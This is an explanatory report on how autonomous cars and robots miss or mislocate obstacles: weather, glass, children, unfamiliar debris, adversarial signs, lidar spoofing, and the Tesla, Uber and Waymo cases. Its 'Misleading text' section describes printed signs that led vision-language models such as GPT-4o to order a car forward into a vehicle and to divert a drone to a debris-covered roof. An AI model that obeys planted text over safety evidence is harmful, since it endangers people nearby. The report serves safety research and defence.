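Snow lowers the camera detector's score by 86% and the lidar detector's by only 6%. Fog is the worst weather for lidar, which is consistent with the light having to cross the fog twice. Glare could still be harmful despite the camera detector's score in sunlight, because the simulated sun may be too mild, and averaging over six cameras facing in all directions would dilute even a total loss in one of them.

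The severity levels have no physical units such as metres of visibility, so a developer cannot use these scores to set a rule for when a vehicle may drive. Recordings of real bad weather are scarcer. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) combines KITTI-C with a real dataset of about 12,000 samples, plus 1,500 from a fog chamber. A US investigation of Tesla also concerns reduced visibility on real roads.

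Ordinary recordings include enough night scenes to study how night affects detection. Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) ran eight detectors on street images from four datasets in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*. In the revised version of the study, the detectors missed an average of 18.8% of adults by day and 37.7% at night.

That average combines two groups with very different results. The four general-purpose detectors went from about 8% to 13%, and the four built for pedestrians went from 29% to 63%. At least three of the pedestrian detectors are usually trained on CityPersons, a set of daytime images. This may explain much of the difference. If so, the night-time figures reflect gaps in training as well as low light.

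### Glass, thin objects and stairs

A clean pane of glass reflects about 4% of the light at each surface, and that light returns to the sensor only when the beam hits the pane nearly head-on. At other angles, a lidar measures the distance to the wall behind the glass instead. With a mirror, the lidar reports points at a distance equal to the full length of the reflected path, as if the room continued behind the wall. Glass reflects sound well, which is one reason to put ultrasound sensors on indoor robots.

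Zang and colleagues list four failure modes for AgniNav, their single-camera system for small robots: reflective or transparent surfaces, thin obstacles, motion blur, and errors at the edges of segmented regions. To guard against the first, they left out image columns with too little valid depth when they made training labels from depth images, so that the network would not learn to treat missing depth as free space.

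When running, however, the robot assigns the maximum range to any direction without a valid prediction, and a planner treats that range as open floor. A glass door may therefore be missing from the scan if the network's confidence in it falls below the threshold.

Across all five robot configurations, AgniNav had five collisions in 160 runs. Zang and colleagues attribute them mainly to reflective or transparent surfaces, narrow passages and motion blur. The impacts were gentle, averaging less than 0.14 m/s. Five collisions are too few to estimate how often glass causes a collision.

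Thin objects can fall between a sensor's measurements. A lidar that fires a beam every 0.5° has beams 3.5 cm apart at a distance of 4 m, so it misses a chair leg 2 cm wide in about 43% of positions. At 2 m the beams are 1.7 cm apart and one always hits the leg, which still leaves the delivery robot from the earlier examples enough room to stop. A beam is certain to hit a vertical cable 5 mm thick only within 0.6 m, which is too close for the robot to stop in time.

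A chair leg 2 cm wide, seen from 4 m away, is 3 pixels wide in the image from a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels. Many networks shrink the image before they analyse it. Song and colleagues describe an image encoder that outputs one set of features per block of 16 × 16 pixels, which makes small objects harder to locate.

Any sensor that measures a single horizontal plane can miss overhanging edges. A lidar at shin height, for example, measures the legs of a table but not its top. Training labels can have the same limitation. When AgniNav was trained with labels from only the middle row of each depth image, the robot completed 26 of 40 runs, compared with 38 when the labels covered the full height of the robot. The full system still missed 2.1% of overhanging hazards on the four-legged robot and 1.1% on the humanoid.

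Descending stairs are harder still, because the hazard is missing floor rather than an object. A horizontal lidar beam passes over the top step and registers open space. A camera mounted 0.5 m above the floor can see downward, but the top edge hides the steps until the robot is close. If the steps are 17 cm high and 28 cm deep, the stairs fall by 17/28, or 0.61, metres per horizontal metre. At a distance of D metres from the top edge, the camera's line of sight over that edge falls by 0.5/D metres per metre. The camera can see a step only when 0.5/D exceeds 0.61, which means the camera must be within 0.82 m of the edge.

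The delivery robot needs 1.5 m to stop from 1.5 m/s. It has to approach the edge of the floor at just under 1 m/s unless its software recognises the edge itself as a warning, for example from a sudden jump in depth.

### Children, partly hidden people and people with mobility aids

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, measured how much detectors depend on seeing particular parts of the body. They ran eight detectors on images of 194,909 people in 31 European cities, with labels showing where 17 joints are and which are hidden. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher on average when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden. The increase was 12.2 points for upper-body joints and 4.7 points for the eyes, ears and nose.

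The effects of hiding different body parts overlap, since a parked car that hides someone's ankles usually hides their knees too. But drivers worry about this very situation, in which a person behind a parked car has only their head and shoulders visible.

Posture had a smaller effect. The miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people standing with their legs together than for people in mid-stride. It was 3 points higher for people seen from the side, as someone crossing the road typically is, than for people facing the camera. The study has no separate result for crouching people because it groups anyone with a clearly bent knee with people walking.

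The evidence on children is more consistent. Li and colleagues found an average miss rate of 43.9% for children and 23.8% for adults. Although they had only 591 labelled children, the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found that earlier detectors performed clearly worse on children. A better detector does not necessarily close the gap. Faster R-CNN, one of the two best detectors in Li and colleagues' comparison, missed 26.1% of children and 5.2% of adults.

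Obstacles that appear small in an image are probably harder to detect because their bounding boxes contain little information. Suppose a detector needs a person to be 50 pixels tall, and a car's camera has a focal length of 1,200 pixels. The detector can find an adult 1.7 m tall at 1,200 × 1.7 / 50 = 41 m, but a child 1.1 m tall only at 26 m. At 30 mph on a slippery road, the car needs about 37 m to stop, so it would stop in time for the adult but not for the child.

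People with mobility aids are highly underrepresented in common training datasets, if present at all, according to *A Comprehensive Crossroad Camera Dataset to Improve Traffic Safety* (Mohr, Kirillova and colleagues, 2023). For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a car park and trained seven detectors on the footage. The best average precision was 72% for people in self-propelled wheelchairs, 44% for pedestrians without an aid and 14% for cane users.

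Wheelchair users are therefore not inherently hard to detect. The low score for cane users comes partly from the detector confusing them with other pedestrians. This matters less for braking than a miss would, because a robot would still stop for the person, though it might not leave room for the cane. The volunteers were students who do not normally use these aids, and the camera stood on a 4 m pole, so the scores may not apply to a pavement robot. The scores also do not measure how a detector trained on ordinary data would perform.

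The results on skin tone are disputed. The first version of the study by Li and colleagues reported that detectors missed dark-skinned people 7.5 percentage points more often than light-skinned people. In the revised version, the average miss rates do not differ significantly, at 29.7% for dark-skinned people and 30.2% for light-skinned people. Three of the general-purpose detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often.

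All the skin-tone labels came from one dataset, which included 789 dark-skinned people. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) cites another study that found better detection of light-skinned people, but argues that small sets of real images cannot separate the effect of skin tone from confounding factors. A large general effect of skin tone looks unlikely on the present evidence, but a smaller one in particular lighting remains possible. Li and colleagues found almost no gender difference by day, but at night the detectors' miss rate was 3.4 percentage points higher for women than for men.

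### The right object in the wrong place

A robot can hit an object that its detector recognised correctly if later steps calculate the object's position wrongly. For example, if a knock turns the camera sideways by 1°, the position error at distance d is d × tan 1°, which is 7 cm at 4 m and 0.52 m at 30 m. The delivery robot's safety margin may absorb the 7 cm error, but an error of 0.52 m can make a pedestrian at the edge of a car's lane appear to be on the pavement.

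A vertical tilt is more dangerous for a system that calculates distance from the point where an object touches the ground. From a camera 1.5 m above the road, the feet of a pedestrian 30 m away are 2.86° below horizontal. If the car tips forward by 1° and the software assumes the camera is level, it measures the angle as 1.86° and calculates a distance of 1.5 / tan 1.86° = 46 m. Hard braking tips a car forward, so this error can arise when the distance matters most. On legged robots, which sway as they walk, AgniNav corrects each image for the tilt that a motion sensor measures.

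Hidden feet have the same effect as the raised forklift fork in the earlier example. If a parked car hides the lowest 0.9 m of a person 10 m ahead, software that treats the lowest visible point as the person's feet will estimate that the person is 25 m away.

Depth measurements don't depend on the assumption about the ground, but the software must assign the right depth to each object. If a fifth of the pixels in the mask for a person 4 m away lie on a wall at 10 m, the average depth is 5.2 m. The median is still 4 m, so it is the safer choice.

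Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety-aware Goal-oriented Semantic Sensing, Communication, and Control for Robotics* that combining unsynchronised sensor data can increase the risk of collision. They give typical rates of 10 to 60 images a second for depth cameras and 5 to 20 scans a second for lidar. At five scans a second, the latest scan can be 0.2 seconds old, and a cyclist crossing at 5 m/s moves a metre in that time. The cyclist's bounding box in the camera image then no longer lines up with the lidar points from the cyclist, and the software may give the box the distance of whatever is behind the cyclist.

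In the tests that Song and colleagues report, misalignment does far more harm than weather. Misalignment in space lowered RoboFusion's score from 69.9 to 58.5, and misalignment in time lowered it to 40.9. No simulated weather condition lowered the score by more than 3 points.

Motion blur can cause misses by reducing an obstacle's contrast in the image. If a robot turns at 57° a second during a 20-millisecond exposure, a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels smears each point over about 12 pixels. A chair leg 3 pixels wide then keeps only a quarter of its contrast. Dim light makes the blur worse because the camera needs longer exposures.

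### What extra sensors and training data recover

A second sensor helps most when its weaknesses differ from those of the first. On nuScenes-C, snow almost disabled the camera-only detector, while the detector with both sensors lost less than 3 points. Results like this bear on the dispute over whether cars can rely on cameras alone.

Corrupted camera data and corrupted lidar data do not affect detection equally, however. Researchers can show this by corrupting one sensor's data at a time. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) corrupts all six camera images while the lidar data stay clean, then does the reverse. In a similar comparison, *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports that every model lost more accuracy from corrupted lidar data than from corrupted images.

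This is probably because these detectors rely on lidar for distance. When RoboFusion lost part of its lidar view, its score fell from 69.9 to 39.5, and images alone did not make up for the missing points.

Bad weather can also degrade both sensors at once. *MambaFusion* (2026), another camera-lidar detector, scores 74.9 on clean data but averages 68.5 across 20 types of corruption. Its developers attribute its comparatively weak result in snow to snow degrading both inputs. *SARFusion* (2026) keeps separate camera, lidar and combined branches and selects the more reliable ones for each object. This can help only if at least one branch is still reliable and the software can identify it.

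Training on data that resemble the conditions of use can greatly improve detection. Song and colleagues built a detector around SAM, a general-purpose image model. With SAM as supplied, the detector's average precision for cars on KITTI-C was 56.8 in simulated rain. After they trained SAM further on driving images with the benchmark's types of corruption, it rose to 86.8, close to the 88.1 on clean data. This is nearly a best case because the training and the test used the same simulated effects, and real rain on a lens may look different.

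The gains from further training can also depend on the confidence threshold. Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained a general-purpose detector, YOLOv12-S, further on pedestrian images. At a threshold of 0.25, the increase in misses associated with a hidden left ankle shrank from 32.7 to 20.9 percentage points, but the overall miss rate rose from 19.8% to 22.9%. With no threshold, the overall miss rate fell from 5.9% to 3.4%. The extra training helped the detector find more people, but with lower confidence, so a developer who kept the 0.25 threshold would have made the robot less safe.

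Some objects remain difficult to detect even with many examples. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *X-World*, generated 72,000 simulated street images from the viewpoints of cars and pavement robots, with more than 25,000 cane users among the pedestrians. They found that models still generally failed to detect the canes. *Towards Robust and Perceptual Inclusive Mobile Robots*, an undated project poster, reports a best result of 8% for canes in an open competition.

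Training cannot restore information that the sensors never recorded. If a step lies below the camera's field of view, or a pedestrian stands in a fully saturated part of the image, the developer has to add or move a sensor, or make the robot drive more slowly.

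## What happens with unfamiliar objects and deliberate deception?

Detection systems miss some obstacles that the sensors record clearly. A mattress that has fallen off a lorry is large, pale and easy to see, but few training datasets contain one. Road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014, according to figures from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American charity, cited in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025).

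### Why a detector can ignore a mattress

Most detectors are closed-set, meaning they report only the classes on a fixed list. During training, everything without a label counts as background, so the network learns to give unlisted objects a low score. If mattresses are not on the list, the detector may therefore draw no box around one. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tested this with computer-generated objects inserted into street images. Faster R-CNN, a standard closed-set detector, had an area under the precision-recall curve (a measure similar to average precision) of less than 2.5%.

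A segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, a widely used set of street images, must assign each of the mattress's pixels to one of 19 classes. If it labels them "vehicle", the car will still stop, although its planner may predict that the mattress will move away. If it labels them "road", it has missed the obstacle.

The confidence score is often no warning, because of the way the network computes it. The network first gives each class a raw score z, then converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

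p(class) = e^(z of that class) / sum of e^z over all classes

Suppose a classifier gives a real truck raw scores of 6 for truck, 1 for person and 0 for road. It converts these scores to a 0.99 probability that the object is a truck. A mattress gets 2, −3 and −3. It looks much less like a truck than the real one does, but it looks even less like a person or road, so the classifier also gives it a 0.99 probability of being a truck.

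The raw score would in principle separate these two cases, but in practice it often fails too. Nekrasov and colleagues placed a chair on a road, and their lidar network labelled it "other vehicle" with a high raw score. They suggest that the network assigns a familiar label because unfamiliar objects tend to appear in familiar surroundings.

### Segmenting whatever looks unusual

Anomaly segmentation adds a second output, a score for how poorly each pixel fits any known class. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, PixOOD, which divides the image into small patches and compares each with 1,000 stored examples of typical features per class. If a patch fits "road" better than any other class, but only 2% of genuine road patches fit as badly, its anomaly score is 0.98. The method needs examples only of normal scenes, not of unfamiliar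 objects such as mattresses.

Besides AP, researchers report a false-alarm rate called FPR95, which is the share of ordinary pixels a method flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of the anomalous pixels.

Three benchmarks are standard for testing the detection of unfamiliar objects in road scenes. Lost and Found contains images of small obstacles that researchers placed on roads. Fishyscapes has one part with objects pasted into street images ("Static") and another drawn from Lost and Found. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), the part drawn from Lost and Found keeps only images whose obstacles fit none of the Cityscapes classes. SegmentMeIfYouCan has one track for small obstacles on the road and one for larger anomalies anywhere in the scene.

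In the table below, the Lost and Found scores come from de Martino and colleagues, and the Fishyscapes scores come from *OoDDINO* (2025). The other scores come from *SAFe*, by Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), who also tested their method on ISSU, a larger and newer benchmark.

| Benchmark | AP (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found, road area only | 87.5 | 1.8 |
| Lost and Found, whole image | 0.2 | 70.5 |
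| Fishyscapes Static | 95.3 | 0.3 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 93.1 | 0.06 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 95.5 | 0.04 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| ISSU, obstacles | 93.8 | 1.7 |
| ISSU, anomalies | 32.1 | 16.9 |

The first two rows show the same network on the same images. The usual scoring ignores everything outside the road and pavement. When de Martino and colleagues scored the whole image, the network also flagged most of the ordinary pixels.

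A car can ignore odd-looking roofs, so its anomaly detector could search only the road. The benchmark takes the road area from hand-drawn labels, which include the obstacle, but a car has to find that area with another network. That network may leave out an obstacle such as a mattress, and the detector would then miss it.

Delić and colleagues use a filter of this kind, which resets the anomaly score wherever a text-prompted model finds road, pavement, plants or sky. The filter reduced false alarms or left them unchanged on most of their test sets, but it raised FPR95 from 6.7% to 11.0% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found. This may be because the "road" region sometimes covers a small obstacle, so the filter erases the obstacle's score.

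Pixel scores are also a poor guide to how often a robot would stop unnecessarily. An FPR95 of 0.04% means 400 false positives in a million road pixels. These are easy to filter out if they are scattered singly, but a single 20 × 20 block of them looks like an obstacle. A developer would need the number of false stops per kilometre, which none of these benchmarks measures.

Slow processing is another obstacle to using these methods. Delić and colleagues' method takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, and a car at 30 mph travels 103 m in that time. De Martino and colleagues sped up PixOOD from 4 to 75 images a second on a computer small enough for a vehicle, using smaller images. With those smaller images, its AP was 39.5% and its FPR95 was 37.4% on railway scenes with artificial obstacles.

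Lidar results are weaker than camera results, partly because unfamiliar objects occupy so few points. A scan in Nekrasov and colleagues' dataset has about 100,000 points, of which a few dozen belong to an unfamiliar object. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports the best result so far, with an AP of 61.3% and an FPR95 of 3.3%. At that false positive rate, about 3,300 points per scan would be wrongly flagged as unfamiliar.

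When results are counted by object, the method found 26% of the unfamiliar objects, and judging from its scores, about 60% of its detections were false. The raw class score alone also found 26%, but about 99% of its detections were false. These counts are somewhat strict because they require an IoU of at least 0.5.

### Mapping occupied space without naming it

An occupancy grid built directly from lidar or depth data doesn't depend on object classes. If several beams end 20 m ahead, the robot can tell that something is there without identifying it. This is probably the most dependable way to detect an unfamiliar object as large as a mattress.

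Low objects are hard to separate from the ground. If the software treats every point less than 15 cm high as ground, it deletes a plank 10 cm thick. With a limit of 5 cm, the plank remains, but if the software assumes the road is flat and it actually rises by 1%, the surface 10 m ahead is 10 cm higher than expected and becomes a false obstacle. Nekrasov and colleagues note that methods for removing the ground are sensitive to such settings and miss many smaller objects.

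A robot that relies on geometry alone also can't distinguish a plastic bag from a stone, or tall grass from a fence. Developers usually want class labels as well, so that a car does not brake hard for every bag.

Occupancy networks predict which cells are occupied and assign each a class from a fixed list. *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025) notes that these networks tend to assign unfamiliar objects to known classes. This does little harm if the planner avoids every occupied cell regardless of class, but it is dangerous if the network labels a mattress as road surface. *ProOOD* (2026) argues that training networks to recognise rare classes better also helps with unknown objects, because it makes them less overconfident.

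### Searching for objects by description

An open-vocabulary detector receives its list of classes as text while it is running. Its developers train an image network and a text network together on captioned pictures, so that a picture and a phrase that match get similar vectors. To find a mattress, the software turns the word into a vector t, computes a vector v for each region of the image, and reports the regions where the similarity

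v · t / (|v| |t|)

exceeds a threshold. No retraining is necessary, but someone has to think of the word "mattress" beforehand.

A general prompt may avoid this problem. The off-road robot in *VLA-R* (2025) used the prompt "obstacle" and found bricks, stone structures and stump-like shapes that its training had not covered, but the paper shows this only in example images and doesn't count misses. In the tests with computer-generated objects, open-vocabulary detectors did far better than Faster R-CNN, but their results changed with the wording, even between general prompts with nearly the same meaning. *T-Rex-Omni* (2025) adds that text prompts work poorly for rare objects that appear in few captioned images, which describes much road debris.

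False alarm rates vary widely between these detectors. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) tested them on 4,400 forest images without people, using search terms that included "person". At a confidence threshold of 0.25, GLIP reported about 21 people per image. OmDet-Turbo reported at least one person in 43% of images, GroundingDINO in 27% and OWLv2 in none. OWLv2's result is hard to interpret without knowing how often it misses people who are present. Forest floors are unlike warehouses and roads, but the differences between detectors are a good reason to measure false alarms separately in each place of use.

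### From a written rule to a region to avoid

Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, use an open-vocabulary model to make a small robot obey rules such as "Don't go under the standing desk". The robot's flat lidar map shows open floor there. Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, turns the rule into a short record containing the type of rule, the object, a safety distance and any speed limits.
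2. An open-vocabulary network marks the pixels that match the object's name. Its outlines are rough, so the software also runs panoptic segmentation, which has sharper outlines, and keeps each panoptic region whose IoU with the rough mask is high enough.
3. Depth data turn those pixels into 3D points. The software collects the points over time and projects them onto the floor map as a region to avoid.
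4. At every control step, a safety filter simulates where the planner's command would take the robot. If the predicted margin is too small, the filter substitutes the safest command it can find among sampled alternatives.

Step 2 both corrects errors and introduces them. Suppose the rough mask for a desk covers 10,000 pixels, and the panoptic region for the desk covers 8,000, of which 7,200 overlap the mask. With an IoU limit of 0.5, the software keeps the region, because its IoU is 7,200/10,800, or 0.67. It drops a 2,000-pixel chair that lies entirely inside the rough mask, because the chair's IoU is 0.2. But if the panoptic network splits the desk into two halves of 4,000 pixels, each half has an IoU of at most 0.4, so the software drops both and the robot has no record of the desk.

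In simulation, Feng and colleagues ran each rule five times and compared their system with one that avoided only physical obstacles.

| Type of rule | Runs | Rule kept | Ran out of time | Rule kept, physical obstacles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of an area | 20 | 100% | 10% | 25% |
| Don't go beneath an object | 25 | 100% | 8% | 80% |
| Keep a set distance | 10 | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Slow down near an object | 30 | 93% | 3% | 17% |
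| Combined rules | 15 | 93% | 20% | 33% |
| Vague warnings | 10 | 100% | 40% | 0% |

In simulation, the robot kept the rule in about 107 of 110 runs, but a robot can also keep the rule by not moving. When given vague warnings, such as to be extra careful near stairs, it failed to reach its goal in four out of ten runs. The failure rate is likely to be higher on a real robot, because the simulated sensors had no noise and the robot always knew its exact position.

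The language step looks fairly dependable. GPT-4o produced a correct record in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight.

Feng and colleagues also tested the standing-desk rule on a real robot in a cluttered office, at up to 0.5 m/s. The robot reached its goal without going under the desk, despite reflective screens and some drift in its position estimate. The system without language took the shortcut beneath the desk. An earlier language-based method marked too large an area and ran out of time.

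A test in one office is limited evidence, and Feng and colleagues report that some failures remain. Oversized masks can still make the robot freeze. A more serious failure occurs when the open-vocabulary network misses the desk, because the filter then has no region to avoid and lets the robot drive under it. The filter can therefore enforce a rule only as reliably as the perception system finds the object. It also has no formal guarantee, because it checks only a short way ahead and samples a limited number of possible commands.

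### Printed patterns and altered signs

In an adversarial attack, someone deliberately causes a perception error. A network's output depends on small contributions from thousands of pixels, so a printed pattern that shifts many of these contributions in the same direction can change the output, even though a person still recognises the object. Researchers distinguish hiding attacks, which cause a missed detection, from appearing attacks, which cause a false detection.

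Traffic signs have been the main test case for deliberate deception. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial system. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested three published hiding attacks on four recent car models. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against networks not used to create the attacks. On the commercial cars, the attacks succeeded in only 2 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car (6.7%).

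Both successful attacks were against the stop-sign function of the same car, and each worked in all three runs. A low average success rate across car models therefore does not mean that every model is safe. One of the two attacks had a reported success rate of only 18.9%. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, worked on none of the cars.

The laboratory figures are higher partly because researchers usually average over single frames, whereas three of the four cars kept a sign in memory once they had detected it. If a sign had been visible for one second, these cars retained it for at least 60 seconds after it was removed, until they had driven past the spot. An attack can hide a sign from such a car only if it works every time the car could detect the sign.

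If the car has ten independent chances to detect the sign and the attack works 90% of the time, the frame-by-frame score is 90%, but the chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If the attack works 50% of the time, that chance is 0.1%. Real frames are not independent, so the true drop is probably smaller. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to account for memory, some attacks' scores fell from about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less.

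Memory makes fake signs more effective, because one false detection is enough. An appearing attack with a 10% chance of success on each of ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer who adds memory to defend against hidden signs therefore needs another check for false ones, such as a map of known signs.

Memory can't fully explain these results, because the only car without it resisted every attack and the car that two attacks fooled had memory. Differences between the commercial networks and the public ones used to design the attacks probably explain much of the rest.

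Wang and colleagues drove only at 5 mph on sunny afternoons and recorded which sign the car displayed to its driver, so the results do not show how a self-driving car would brake.

### False lidar returns

Lidar measures distance by timing reflected light, so false light at the right moment can change the distances it measures. A return that appears 10 nanoseconds early makes an object appear 1.5 m too close. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) describes attacks that create false objects or shift measured positions in this way. Mapping obstacles without classifying them does not protect against these attacks, because it treats any cluster of returns as an obstacle.

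Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses and give them a recognisable signature, which makes it harder for an attacker to send a matching false return. However, *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes a later attack that removes real objects from the data without needing to match the timing.

A false reading does not necessarily cause a crash. *SoK* (2025) traces attacks through the whole driving system and lists the conditions for a collision. An attack that hides an object causes a collision only if lidar outweighs the other sensors when their data are combined, the interference is nearly continuous, and the error affects the planner when the object is close. A second sensor can prevent the collision, but not reliably in detectors that depend heavily on lidar for distance.

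False returns can also corrupt a robot's estimate of its own position. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) shifted the position estimates of lidar-based mapping software in urban and indoor settings. Such an error moves every keep-out zone on a stored map relative to the real floor. Their defence compares the lidar's estimate with data from motion sensors, which laser light does not affect. It detected the attacks and reduced the drift. Motion sensors accumulate errors over time, so they are better for detecting sudden shifts than gradual ones.

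### Misleading text

Ordinary writing can mislead robots that use a vision-language model to make decisions. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a small robot car with another vehicle directly in its way. The correct command was to stop. The table shows how often the model told the car to proceed, with and without a printed sign that encouraged it to.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the other vehicle | Sign beside the route |
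|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 88% | 93% |
| InternVL2.5 | 17% | 54% | 42% |

In one case, GPT-4o's written reasoning mentioned a possible collision and then cited the sign as evidence that going forward was safe. The model that was better at reading text was also easier to mislead. In a separate flight simulation, a drone always chose a clear roof over one covered in debris when there was no sign, but a sign diverted it to the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs.

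Both models date from 2024, so these rates may not apply to current ones. More recently, *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) studied notes placed in view of robot arms, and *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) studied teams of robots. The second study gave the text directly to the language model, so its success rates are an upper limit for attacks through a camera.

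Burbano and colleagues suggest filtering out written instructions, training models to disregard them, and developing defences with provable limits, but they did not measure any of these. A car can't disregard all text, because it must obey road signs.

A simpler precaution is to let distance measurements override the model. In the robot-car test, a brake based on lidar and the stopping-distance formula would have stopped the car regardless of the sign. This precaution would not have helped the drone, which had to identify which of two roofs was safe to land on.

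## What has gone wrong in vehicles and robots already in use?

The best-documented failures on public roads and pavements involved everyday conditions and encounters, such as glare, floodwater, traffic cones and a woman pushing a bicycle, and none involved an attacker. Most of the evidence concerns cars, because an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, requires companies to report certain crashes of cars with automated driving or driver assistance. The order does not cover pavement robots.

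Some statements in the resulting files are stronger evidence than others. A recall report is the company's own account of a defect, written on a government form. When NHTSA opens an investigation, the opening file contains allegations and concerns that the agency may later drop. Findings about cause are rarer, and the most thorough come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates selected accidents but cannot order a recall.

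Sorting the cases by the stage that failed is useful because each stage needs a different remedy. For example, a better detector would not have helped a car that detected floodwater and drove on.

### Poor visibility that the software did not notice

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also introduced "degradation detection", software meant to recognise when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver.

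NHTSA suspects that Tesla's FSD software often fails in conditions that reduce visibility, such as glare and airborne dust. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes in such conditions, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA describes these findings as grounds for concern but has not concluded that the cars have a defect.

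An alert just before impact is almost useless. At 60 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 100 m to stop, so the alert has to come at least 3.7 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle at that speed.

Tesla began work on an update to the degradation software on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

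On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case, which covers an estimated 2.4 million cars, to an engineering analysis. At this stage the agency examines a suspected defect more closely before deciding whether to seek a recall. In July it sent Tesla 24 requests, published as NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the investigators consider particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. In another, NHTSA asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.

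NHTSA asked how often the degradation software warns correctly, warns needlessly and fails to warn, and how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view and the alert. These answers may be the most useful, because investigators could use the warning frequencies to calculate the system's precision and recall.

In April 2025 Tesla said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If this means using the sensor's raw readings, it could recover detail that image processing had discarded, but not detail lost in saturated pixels. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has also written that FSD "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asked Tesla whether that statement is accurate and set a deadline of 12 August 2026 for its answers.

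The nine crashes are not enough to determine whether cars need radar or lidar, because the file contains no comparison with cars that have them. Adding these sensors may not fully solve the problem. Zoox, whose robotaxis carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, issued a recall related to smoke in July 2026.

### Changing labels and thin barriers

In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety operator behind the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. In 2019, the NTSB published its reconstruction of what the car's software had calculated during the last six seconds before the impact.

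| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | – |
| 5.2 | Other | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternately | Along the next lane and none, alternately |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | None, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

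The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. At 44 mph, that is about 110 m, more than twice the distance the car needed to stop. Tracking failed because Uber's software discarded her recorded positions each time it changed her label, and had to start estimating her velocity again. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along her lane, although a person walking at 1.4 m/s crosses a lane in about 2.5 seconds.

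The car could probably have stopped in time if its software had correctly predicted Herzberg's path 2.5 seconds before impact. The car was then about 49 m away, and the stopping-distance formula gives 42 m for a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s². The software never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian because its design did not account for people crossing the road outside a marked crossing. A planner that ignored labels and tracked every solid object in the same way might have predicted her path correctly.

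Uber had programmed its software to wait one second after detecting a danger before starting an emergency manoeuvre, because the company was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The pause began 1.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If the car had braked at 6 m/s² as soon as the pause began, it would still have hit her, but at about 23 mph.

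The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she had been looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. The software did have the tracking fault, but the NTSB did not name it as the cause of the death.

Waymo's 16 collisions with gates and chains between December 2022 and December 2024 did much less harm, and none caused an injury. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo counts seven that NHTSA had already cited and nine that the company disclosed later. The recall covered 1,212 vehicles.

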